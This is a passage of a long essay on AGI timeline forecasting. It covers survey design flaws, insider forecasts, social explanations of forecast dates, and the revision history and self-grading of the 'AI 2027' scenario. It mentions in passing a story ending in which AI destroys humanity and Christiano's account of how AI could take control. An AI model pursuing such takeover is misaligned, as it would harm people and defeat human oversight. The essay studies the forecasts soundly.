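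The objection about percentages was harder to answer. The institute reported a 23% chance of rapid progress, but 23% was the share of panelists the average expert expected to choose "rapid". In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows why these are different quantities. In an example adapted from titotal's, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The share this person expects to choose "rapid" is therefore 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

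At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, but replied that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that, and suggested asking people directly for their own probability and adding a second question that could be scored. That would be a clear improvement and would also help with the AGI question.

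A survey's results depend as much on who answers as on how the questions are worded. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who chose to take its survey the year before gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that participants who expected such AI by 2030 did about as well on that survey's 2025 questions as those who expected it later, so short-range accuracy doesn't show which group to believe.

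### The word of an insider

Employees of AI companies use models months before the public does, and they know how much of the companies' research those models are doing. The companies' leaders tend to name much earlier dates than the panel, between 2026 and 2029. 80,000 Hours notes that these leaders know the most about the next systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. They also have a commercial interest in being believed.

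Seeing more evidence doesn't settle the question of timelines, even for insiders. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. An insider can report accurately what a model did last month and still be no better than others at judging what it implies.

Paul Christiano has had unusual access. He led work on alignment (making AI do what people intend) at OpenAI, was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In a November 2026 interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), speaking as a private citizen, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He also described how AI could take control and why the companies' security is too weak to prevent theft of their models. Listeners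 can dispute those arguments, but they can't tell how much of the one-in-three figure, if any, depends on things he has seen in private.

His forecast will also be hard to score. As Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until their security and alignment are ready. If they do, the forecast's condition won't be met, and nobody will learn whether his one-in-three estimate was right.

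### The revisions of November 2026

Christiano's interview appeared during a wave of revisions. Lifland's group had just moved its forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. According to Mowshowitz, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in the year, Sentinel had listed its forecasters' medians as 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. The middle one is 2031, but the average is about 2036, and the group's single date did not show the twenty-year spread.

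Most of these revisions in the same direction probably have the same few causes, so together they are weaker evidence than they look. Lifland's group was responding to METR's assessment of Anthropic. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that he was already shortening his own timeline when he heard Christiano, whose words he says "carry considerable weight". Häggström can reasonably give weight to Christiano's opinion, but anyone else who counts both of them is partly counting Christiano twice.

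Mowshowitz thought the revisions were broadly right, but wrote that "you should have made a lot of these updates months ago." Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. He also worried that some people were now overreacting by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

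His complaint is only partly fair, because an outsider's confirmation is stronger evidence than a company's own claim. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's progress has doubled in speed. The company would certainly announce a real doubling, and has a 60% chance of announcing one that hasn't happened. The announcement should raise the listener's probability to 1 ÷ 1.6, or about 63%. If an outside team with access, of a kind that is right nine times out of ten, then confirms the claim, the probability rises to about 94%. The listener can reasonably make a small revision after the announcement and a large one after the outside report.

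The complaint does apply to people who were already sure what METR would say. If they knew its report would make them predict an earlier date, they had no reason to wait for it.

### When to defer

Someone who has to make a decision and can't study the subject can reasonably defer to experts if most of the dates they give would lead to the same decision. An official deciding whether a ten-year plan should allow for AGI only needs to know that many informed people think it could arrive in that time. 80,000 Hours compares this to an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode, where the lack of consensus is no reason to board. AI forecasters deserve less trust than aircraft engineers, who have seen many aeroplanes, because nobody has seen AGI arrive, but the comparison still justifies precautions that cost little.

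Deferring to experts is much less useful when a decision depends on whether the date is 2030 or 2050, because asking a different group of experts or wording the question differently can change the answer by more than 20 years. An insider's word is most useful on facts the insider has observed, especially if someone without a stake in the company has checked them, and deserves less weight on when those facts will lead to AGI.

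Someone who defers to others for a date also doesn't know what should change it. Suppose a person adopted the 2023 survey's date of 2047 for AI that can do every task, then learned in September 2026 that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. The researchers surveyed had expected that to take decades longer, but the survey doesn't show how much their 2047 date depended on that expectation, so the person has to wait for their next answers.

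## Why are arrival dates read as signs of belief or belonging?

People who adopt an arrival date without the reasoning behind it usually got it from others they trust. Outsiders notice this, and so some critics attribute the date to the forecaster's social circle. They compare AI forecasts to religious prophecy, advertising, a local creed or a conspiracy theory. AI risk researchers have made similar accusations against one another, sometimes about dates that seemed suspiciously late.

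### Faith, money and San Francisco

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, named the religious reading in the title of his 2010 book, *Apocalyptic AI*. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer mocks people who are waiting for an "AI rapture". He points out that many societies have expected a sudden break in history to end their troubles. For example, a Xhosa girl in southern Africa told her people that killing their cattle would bring rebirth and drive off the British, and a famine followed. He attributes the current wave of such hopes to dissatisfaction with modern life and a natural tendency to think one's own time is the most important in history.

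deBoer's best evidence is a remark by Scott Alexander in a post about screening embryos for disease. deBoer praises the post as patient and thorough, but near the end Alexander wonders in passing whether people in 2070 will still be growing old and taking insulin. deBoer objects that Alexander dropped his usual standard of evidence there without seeming to notice. The criticism of the passage is fair, because it gives no reasons, though Alexander has argued for early dates at length elsewhere.

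Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, goes further and infers that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". This doesn't follow, because an old fear can still turn out to be right. People told stories about great floods long before anyone could measure a river, and those stories have no bearing on whether a river will flood next week. deBoer offers a version of the religious reading that can be tested, since he thinks the fear of death is part of AI's appeal. If that fear shaped forecasts, the predicted dates should cluster near the end of the forecasters' own lives, but researchers who checked old predictions didn't find this pattern.

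The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna put the commercial reading in the title of their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. *The Myth of AGI*, published by Tech Policy Press, supports this reading by pointing to definitions of AGI, which it says mainly serve the finances of the organisations trying to build it or the mystique of fringe ideologies. In a leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that can generate $100 billion in profit. Investors would be right to read a date for AGI in that sense as a profit forecast.

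Some critics also apply the commercial reading to warnings. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* contends that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Even if that is correct, a warning can attract investors to a company and still be true, and the person who gave it may have wanted the opposite effect.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, describes early dates as the shared opinion of one city, which he calls the "San Francisco Consensus". Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes an essay in which Schmidt lists its premises: ever-larger models will keep bringing rapid progress, superintelligence may emerge within two to five years, and the benefits will be unprecedented. In a talk in Paris in July 2025, Schmidt gave the period as two to six years and said that his colleagues had "all basically convinced themselves" of it. In a podcast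 interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Moonshots 241 w/ Eric Schmidt*, he said that everyone in San Francisco believes it, "everyone I know, anyway".

Schmidt uses the label for a belief he takes seriously. Sadki, in *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*, reports that Schmidt himself expects superintelligence within a decade, but also warned the Paris audience that "it's not necessarily true that the consensus is true". Sadki adds that the belief may help to fulfil itself, because the people who hold it control hundreds of billions of dollars. Outsiders therefore have good reason to care what these people believe, since money buys computing power. Spending was also one of the inputs that Cotra forecast fairly well in 2020. But a forecaster can enter that spending directly into a calculation, and also treating the investors' confidence as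 expert opinion would count their confidence twice.

The comparison with conspiracy theories comes from Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (also circulated as *Are you feeling it?*) in *MIT Technology Review*. Heaven calls a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) highlights a remark that Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion, makes in Heaven's article, where he sees "magical thinking" in popular ideas of AGI. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, points out in the same article that computers and the internet existed when people called them the future, whereas AGI doesn't. That difference is real, but it applies to anything people forecast before it arrives.

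The comparison is more damaging if believers treat every outcome as confirmation. Internet of Bugs makes this charge in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, claiming that no evidence could change such people's predictions because they simply move the date. The charge would apply to a forecaster who writes "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, but it is much less fair to a group that defines its milestones in advance and publicly grades its own predictions.

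### An accusation from inside the field

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that people in and around AI were under pressure to believe in early dates and to say so. She cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, within ten years. She treated researchers' hostile replies to Gary Marcus as a sign of the field's attitude to public criticism. One researcher she quoted shared much of her distrust of talk about AGI but said she had left out context, and she added a note. She also objected that some people with reasons for early dates kept those reasons secret.

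Alexander first objected to the word "scam", which he thought unfair to people who honestly report biased reasoning. He accepted that businesses were probably too optimistic. But most of the people he knew arguing for early dates worked for nonprofits, and many of those Taylor criticised were professors, so he thought business optimism mattered little. His main objection was that Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay alleging a bias towards late dates. If so, the essay she did write shouldn't change readers' minds.

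Taylor answered that a lawyer can argue for anything, but courts still hear cases because some turn out stronger than others. She didn't think she could have made an equally good case for the opposite bias without lying.

Other readers soon described reasons researchers might favor late dates. Researchers who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier hype, worried about the field's reputation and considered late dates more scientifically respectable. Several of the most famous researchers had said publicly that AGI was far away. Taylor accepted that there was also pressure to agree with mainstream opinion, including its fairly late dates, and said an analysis could account for both. Another participant added that universities and think tanks benefit when a technology looks dangerous, because governments then want their advice.

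Alexander's argument was stronger, because a list of pressures in one direction can't show which way the overall bias runs. Taylor was right that such pressures can differ in strength, but finding out whether they do requires a way to measure them. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

Later events have supported the people Taylor suspected more than they have supported her conclusion. One of the original commenters wrote six years later that AI's promoters, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that most people underrated it. But not every early date has held up. *2025 in AI predictions* looked at predictions about 2025 from the preceding two years or so and found that most overestimated AI. It notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect impressive AI. The members of Todd's panel,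 who all answered the same questions, mostly underestimated it.

### When a belief's origin matters

Alexander's objection applies the general rule that an observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. We can use the same rule to judge when a listener should trust a belief less because of its social origin.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by 2035. His friend, whose whole circle expects it by then, says she does too. Suppose there was a 90% chance she would say this if AGI will arrive by 2035, and an 80% chance if it won't. Her opinion then raises the listener's probability only to about 33% (0.27 ÷ 0.83). If she thinks more independently, and had only a 30% chance of saying it if AGI won't arrive by then, his probability rises to about 56% (0.27 ÷ 0.48).

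Sceptics' testimony loses its value in the same way. Suppose a professor works in a department where late dates are a sign of seriousness, so he has a 90% chance of saying AGI won't arrive by 2035 if that is true and an 80% chance if it is false. A listener who was already 70% confident that it won't arrive by then would become only 72% confident after hearing him.

A speaker's motives matter less when her argument rests on evidence that the listener can check. If a friend cites METR's record of the tasks that AI can complete, the listener can examine the tasks, the scores and the fitted curve. The friend's reasons for citing it don't affect whether the curve is rising. Her motives still matter for anything the listener can't check, including what she left out. Someone who wants AGI to come soon may show only the charts that suggest it will, so the listener should also look at the evidence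 her opponents cite.

A related complaint is that many people in the AI safety community believe in early dates because the people around them do, and only afterwards learned the good argument they can repeat. The critic who made this complaint thinks such people are easy to recognise, because they can't discuss examples in depth or name the open questions.

Others replied that it is normal to be persuaded by someone else's argument, that most people do check whether it makes sense, and that few people have first-hand reasons for any belief that is hard to verify. These are good replies to the suggestion that borrowed beliefs are foolish, but a listener who hears ten people repeat one argument without checking it has still heard only one argument.

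Dates that people adopt from others can also influence funding. The same critic had spoken to more than five funders about research on enhancing human intelligence, and all of them said the research didn't matter because AI would arrive so soon. If they all took the date from the same source, one mistake in that source could have cost the field most of its potential funding.

Stories about motives are also too easy to invent. In his Astral Codex Ten retrospective on Cotra's calculation, Alexander listed what he considered bad criticisms of AI forecasts. One is that forecasters choose a late date for AGI so that nobody can check the prediction, and another is that they choose an early one so that they can expect to live forever. One or the other of these accusations can be made against almost any date, so neither helps a listener judge one.

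### Was the 2050 date respectably late?

Cotra's median of about 2050 prompted the opposite suspicion to Taylor's, that pressure to avoid looking absurd had kept the date late enough for serious people to accept. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* wrote that any bureaucracy can get a 169-page report with equations and graphs from someone who "very sincerely" reaches a conclusion that doesn't shock it. The commenter was suggesting that an organisation can choose people whose honest conclusions will suit it, not accusing Cotra of dishonesty.

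The main evidence is how she later changed her mind. When she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she wrote that the changes came mostly from further thought and conversation and less from events. Her estimate also moved in the same direction as opinion around her. One reader argued that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress in 2020, she might have adjusted some other input until the date looked reasonable again. But the largest change in the general mood came after her revision, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

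Alexander looked into the suspicion and found it less convincing than he had expected. The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, for which Cotra knew of only two systematic studies. She based her figure on one, a study of image recognition. A colleague's summary of the other suggested that the computation needed for a task halved every 13 to 36 months. Even halving every 13 months is an improvement of only 1.9 times a year, so she could not have found the right number in either study.

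She applied her own judgement when she slowed the first study's rate from 1.7 to about 1.3 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, that adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the gap between 1.3 and the real rate of about 3. So even if social pressure caused the whole adjustment, most of the error in this input has another explanation. Pressure could have had more influence on other inputs, such as how capable the first transformative model had to be, which was one of the things she changed in 2022, but nothing published so far can settle whether it did.

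The argument about her employer is harder to judge. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a forum discussion, critics claimed that Open Philanthropy favoured late dates and low estimates of risk. One critic said that Open Philanthropy's contest for essays challenging its views gave all the prize money to people who argued for even later dates and lower risk. People familiar with the organisation's work replied that many staff had median estimates of under 30 years, and that most of its spending on AI safety was meant for scenarios in which AI came early.

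Some of these claims can be compared with records. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy suggested earlier dates. An engineer who worked on it said that its basic model existed by December 2021 and that a nearly final version was ready well before ChatGPT came out. That account counts against the suspicion a cynic might have that Open Philanthropy held the report back until ChatGPT had made earlier dates respectable.

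Anyone who explains Cotra's forecast as conformity also has to specify whose opinion she was conforming to. In 2020 she forecast that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. According to a participant in the discussion, superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030. If she had wanted to agree with respectable opinion outside her field, she would have forecast far less spending and a later date.

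Nobody had to determine her motives to correct the calculation. Someone who suspected that the date was too respectable could have guessed that it was too late, but not by how much. Measuring the improvement in algorithms showed both the direction and the size of the error.

### The sceptics' own incentives

Sceptics can also gain from their position. A professor can protect a field's reputation, and an author can sell books and subscriptions to people who are tired of hype. These incentives don't make them wrong, but a reader who discounts Brockman's optimism because OpenAI needs investors should consider the sceptics' incentives too.

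deBoer's central argument does poorly on Alexander's test. He writes that tomorrow being much like today is "easily the best bet" anyone can make, and that everyone who predicted the end of the world has been wrong. Somebody could have written this in any year, including the year before a real upheaval. It is a good reason to start with a low probability that AI will transform society soon, but it can't tell a reader whether to raise that probability after seeing new results.

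His comparison with the Human Genome Project is more useful, because it involves a real technology whose promise impressed experts. He recalls predictions that the project would transform medicine and even help to end death, and calls the results underwhelming. A forecaster could reasonably use such cases to estimate how often technologies that excite experts achieve less than they expected.

deBoer also made claims about the technology itself, which readers can check. He wrote that language models don't reason and that their achievements are mostly "tricks". Those claims have aged badly since OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. His objection that a system with unpredictable errors is too risky for critical work is stronger, and the gap between METR's horizons at 50% and 80% success supports it.

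deBoer's essay also shows how unreliable guesses about motives can be. The political scientist Yascha Mounk had criticised people who dismissed AI, and deBoer guessed that Mounk felt judged for letting AI do most of his writing. Mounk objected strongly, and deBoer added a note saying that he believed Mounk's denial but still thought the guess had been natural.

### How forecasters invite the suspicion

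Forecasters give their critics many reasons to read dates this way. Alexander's remark about 2070 shows how a date can become a background assumption that people bring into unrelated subjects without defending it. Slang adds to the impression of a group with its own creed. Tech Policy Press recalls that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at the office. In the discussion about Open Philanthropy, one participant complained of people "trading their stupid little timelines as if they were astrological signs". A bare year works well as a sign of belonging because people can exchange it in a sentence and use it to judge who is on their side.

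The dates also tend to move together. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how expectations of early AGI spread after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, in late 2024. Scepticism grew during 2025, and then in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. Throughout, it says, AI was "gradually but relentlessly" becoming more useful. Shared evidence explains some of the movement. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo's group moved its dates earlier, partly because METR's measurements showed a faster trend. But if opinion reverses twice while the technology improves fairly steadily, the mood of the group probably explains some of the change.

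Some forecasters' financial stakes make the problem worse even for those who have none. deBoer complains that the hosts of a *New York Times* technology podcast regularly interview executives and academics who gain if people think AI is valuable. Listeners who mostly hear dates from such guests will associate early dates with salesmanship, and may then distrust an independent forecaster who names the same year.

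Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether their suspicions are justified. One participant in the Open Philanthropy discussion remembered a private talk in 2018 hosted by people close to the organisation. The hosts took early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared that others would conclude AI was important and join in without worrying about the risk. That is a respectable reason for silence. But if the recollection is right, the dates people stated in public were later than some they held in private, the opposite of the bias Taylor alleged.

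In the replies to Taylor, defenders of secrecy compared early dates with the knowledge that nuclear weapons were possible, which scientists once had good reason to keep quiet. If two techniques would work well together, giving that as the reason AGI is near could prompt someone to combine them. As a compromise, one reader proposed that forecasters publish their full probability distribution and say roughly how much of it rests on reasons they won't share and how much on past trends and other public evidence. Outsiders still couldn't check the private part, but they would know roughly how much they were taking on trust.

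## What happened when the authors of "AI 2027" changed their dates?

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027" on 3 April 2025. About a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast. Over the next nineteen months the authors moved their dates later and then earlier again. They recorded the changes, so readers can compare their forecasts with what politicians, journalists and critics thought they had forecast.

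"AI 2027" is a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding to speed up AI research. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. In one of the story's two endings, people slow development and survive. In the other, companies and countries race ahead and the AI destroys humanity.

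### What the authors claimed in April 2025

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) introduced *AI 2027* as their "best guess" and said that their goal was "predictive accuracy". They also called the scenario "one of many possible futures" and said that they had set themselves "an impossible task". These warnings were mostly about the course of events. They compared their work to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, which allows for doubt about the fighting but takes the date as given. Their opening sentence, however, was about the effects of superhuman AI "over the next decade", a much longer period than the title suggests.

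Scott Alexander, a co-author, was clearer about the date in his announcement the same day on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, which he subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 during the project, but the group kept 2027 because it was still the year he thought most likely and because it "would be annoying to change". The other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly.

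"AI 2027" describes itself in its introduction as a best guess. A best guess can also have a one-in-five chance of being right, but that description leaves a very different impression. In August 2026 Lifland told Daniel Filan (2026), in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, that the authors had chosen what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing, and then filled in details that they knew were individually improbable. He recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs have in the story.

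The year was soon in the headlines. In May, the *New York Times* published Ross Douthat's conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

### A disappointing summer

By August 2025 the mood in the industry had changed. In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, Goldman (2025) noted that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had seemed eager in January to say that AGI was close, but now said the term wasn't useful.

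On 9 August David Sacks, then the White House special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" (a longer extract appears in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). Sacks argued that these narratives relied on a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself and leaves the others behind. He said the best models instead had similar benchmark scores, kept overtaking one another and were becoming more specialised. Fortune (2025) reported that he also expected AI to leave the economy more competitive and decentralised than many people had feared. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quoted his caveat that "the AI race is highly dynamic so this could change". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and said that the idea of imminent AGI had been proven wrong.

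Sacks described the market accurately, but August 2025 was too early to test a take-off that "AI 2027" had placed in 2027. "AI 2027" called its chapter on mid-2025 "Stumbling Agents" and predicted that agents would be "in practice unreliable". In its scenario, OpenBrain's rivals were only three to nine months behind. Close competition between imperfect products was therefore roughly what it predicted for that point. Such competition would count against the scenario if it continued after AI had taken over most AI research.

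The first detailed outside check came in October, when *Checking in on AI-2027* compared two forecasts for August with the scores of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. *AI 2027* had predicted 65% on OSWorld, which tests computer use, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software. The model scored 62% and 82%. The post concluded that the predictions were "late by weeks, not months".

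Commenters were less impressed. The authors had predicted only four or five months ahead, so being a month or more late meant that progress was 20% to 33% slower than predicted, and some calculations gave a much larger shortfall. The 82% score also depended on letting the model make many attempts in parallel, and the OSWorld score came from a revised version of the test. A more important objection to the scenario as a whole was that even a firm sceptic would probably have made similar predictions for 2025. One commenter's own expectations differed from the scenario's only from the start of 2027, when its AI no longer needs humans to do AI research. The 2025 results can therefore show whether AI was improving at the expected pace, but they provide very little evidence about whether that improvement will lead to a take-off.

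### "Around 2030"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress seemed "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He said the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". His usual answer had become "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On 22 November the authors added a note to the scenario's introduction, where they explained that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year" and that their medians had been "somewhat longer".

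Gary Marcus declared the scenario dead, having called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out. He reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was angry at being misled. He thought the government and the economy had been relying on a fantasy, and that podcasters had helped by promoting the scenario while refusing to let him answer it. He also wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was".

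Marcus could fairly say that Kokotajlo no longer expected AGI before 2030, but the claim about Trump's term doesn't follow from the new date. If Kokotajlo's median was mid-2030 and his uncertainty was as wide as the hypothetical forecaster's in the first section (σ = 0.8), he would have given AGI about a 32% chance of arriving before the term ends in January 2029. A chance of one in three is a good reason to doubt any plan that either depends on early AGI or rules it out.

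Readers of Mowshowitz's newsletter disagreed about the revision. One respected the authors' candour but had lost confidence in them because they seemed to add a year each time they discussed their dates, from 2027 to 2028, 2029 and then 2030. Another thought moving the date by a few years made no difference to the scenario's message.

The authors later published their past medians for AGI in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table below shows some of them. The entries for April 2026 apply the shift of about 18 months that Kokotajlo and colleagues announced that month. Some of the oldest entries are rough conversions from forecasts that used other definitions.

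| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

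The first reader was right that Kokotajlo's dates had kept moving later since publication. Counting from the 2027 in the title overstates the change by a year, because his median was already 2028 in April 2025. Over the longer record, the largest changes in both columns were towards earlier dates, and Kokotajlo's median moved more than forty years earlier between 2018 and 2022.

### The January headlines

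The revision reached a much larger audience in January 2026, after the group had released its new model. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Other newspapers reprinted the story, including the Irish Examiner, which reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom" and that the new forecast for superintelligence was 2034. The trade site eWeek presented the change as a reprieve in *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, though Kokotajlo regarded the extra time as a brief opportunity to act.

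The authors replied that several newspapers had wrongly implied that the group was once confident about 2027. Several had also compared the old mode with a new median, or with the new model's output at its median settings. Some had attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the default settings there were Lifland's, and Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did. The 2034 figure probably came from those settings. Comparing it with the arrival of superintelligence in the scenario, by early 2028, would suggest that Kokotajlo had moved his date by six years or more. His median for AGI had moved by only about two and a half years since publication.

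The newspaper reporter quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published", which corrected the impression given by the story's headline and opening paragraph. The reporter also mentioned that Altman wanted OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which does not suggest that the industry had given up on early dates. The authors wrote to each publication, and the only one that answered denied making a mistake. The authors also admitted that they had not made their old medians or their new mode easy to find.

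### The authors' own grades

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions they had made for 2025. For each quantitative prediction, they compared the actual pace of change with the pace in the scenario. AI Futures Project reported that the quantitative measures had together moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on track.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
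| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The group graded itself more harshly on SWE-bench than its admirer had in October, probably because it left out results that relied on many parallel attempts. Scores rose 2.5 points from 72%, while the group had predicted a rise of 13. Other forecasters surveyed that year also overestimated progress, expecting a score of 88% by the end of December when the actual score was 81%. Epoch AI didn't think such misses should change forecasters' views much.

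Progress fell furthest short of the forecast in how much AI was speeding up research, mainly because AI 2027 started from too high an estimate. The authors had lowered their estimate of this speedup for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of the year was about what AI 2027 had originally assumed for the start of its scenario.

The overall grade depends on how the results are combined. The authors chose the less flattering method, basing the 65% on averages across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Averages also hide which predictions failed. Under an assessment on the blog Second Thoughts, one participant cited AI companies' revenue as 80% of the predicted level, and another explained that this figure combined revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with valuations, which were behind.

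Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace implies a shorter delay than the January headlines suggested. The scenario's take-off runs through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 moves it to 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected slower growth in computing power and staff, so they put the take-off between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, which by the same division gives August 2027 to December 2028. In August Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%.

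AI's usefulness in everyday work was much further behind the scenario. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures OpenAI and Google had published on how well AI performed on work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the time horizon in the original scenario was 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 114 times as long as Google's. A factor of 111 is 6.8 doublings, or 27 months of progress at four months per doubling. OpenAI's internal horizon was also growing more slowly than the scenario's.

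Only a small part of that factor comes from the scenario running ahead of the benchmarks. The scenario exceeded estimates based on the models' test scores by a factor of about 3.4. The rest is the gap between the tests and daily work, since those estimates were already 33 times OpenAI's internal figure. Naam's criticism therefore applies to anyone who extends METR's trend, and it matters most for a scenario in which AI has to do real research. It doesn't refute the November evidence from Anthropic, because a company can speed up its research with AI that still fails at long tasks.

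### "In 2027 after all"

In April 2026 Kokotajlo's group moved its dates earlier and reminded readers that it had promised to revise them in either direction. It cited the faster trend in time horizons and the revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. It also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automated research even sooner than the group did. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in August. Kokotajlo still had an audience in Washington after the earlier postponement, and AI Futures Project published the testimony he gave to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

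The November update, prompted mainly by METR's report on Anthropic, was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Lifland and colleagues expected the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. They warned that they had written quickly and might have made errors. Their title left out the condition and the odds. "After all" also suggests that the group had predicted 2027 and then abandoned the prediction, which was close to the account it had tried to correct in January.

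Some of the coverage was more careful than the title. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune"), reported that Kokotajlo felt fear, sadness and anger, and wrote in its headline that a superhuman AI researcher "may" arrive next year. It included the condition about a slowdown, and reported that METR had only guessed at AI's share of the acceleration and that the public report left out some of the supporting evidence. Croxton's article was headlined "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". "As soon as" gives only the early end of a forecast, so the phrase could accurately describe the view of someone who thinks next year is very unlikely.

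Tadepalli, a sceptic who thought people were revising too quickly, described the odds correctly but then summed them up as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". That overstates a 35–65% chance of a milestone that the group ranks below superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separated the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. He thought it would be wrong to dismiss people who expect superintelligence soon as charlatans, since they include AI pioneers and forecasters with impressive records. Williams's scepticism is more useful than Krishnan's because it doesn't depend on what happens in any one year.

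Mowshowitz wrote that "past predictive failures are not what is important". That is sound advice for someone who must prepare for both early and late arrival, but it is less helpful to someone deciding how much to trust the group, because past failures are some of the best evidence for that decision.

### The authors, their readers and the title

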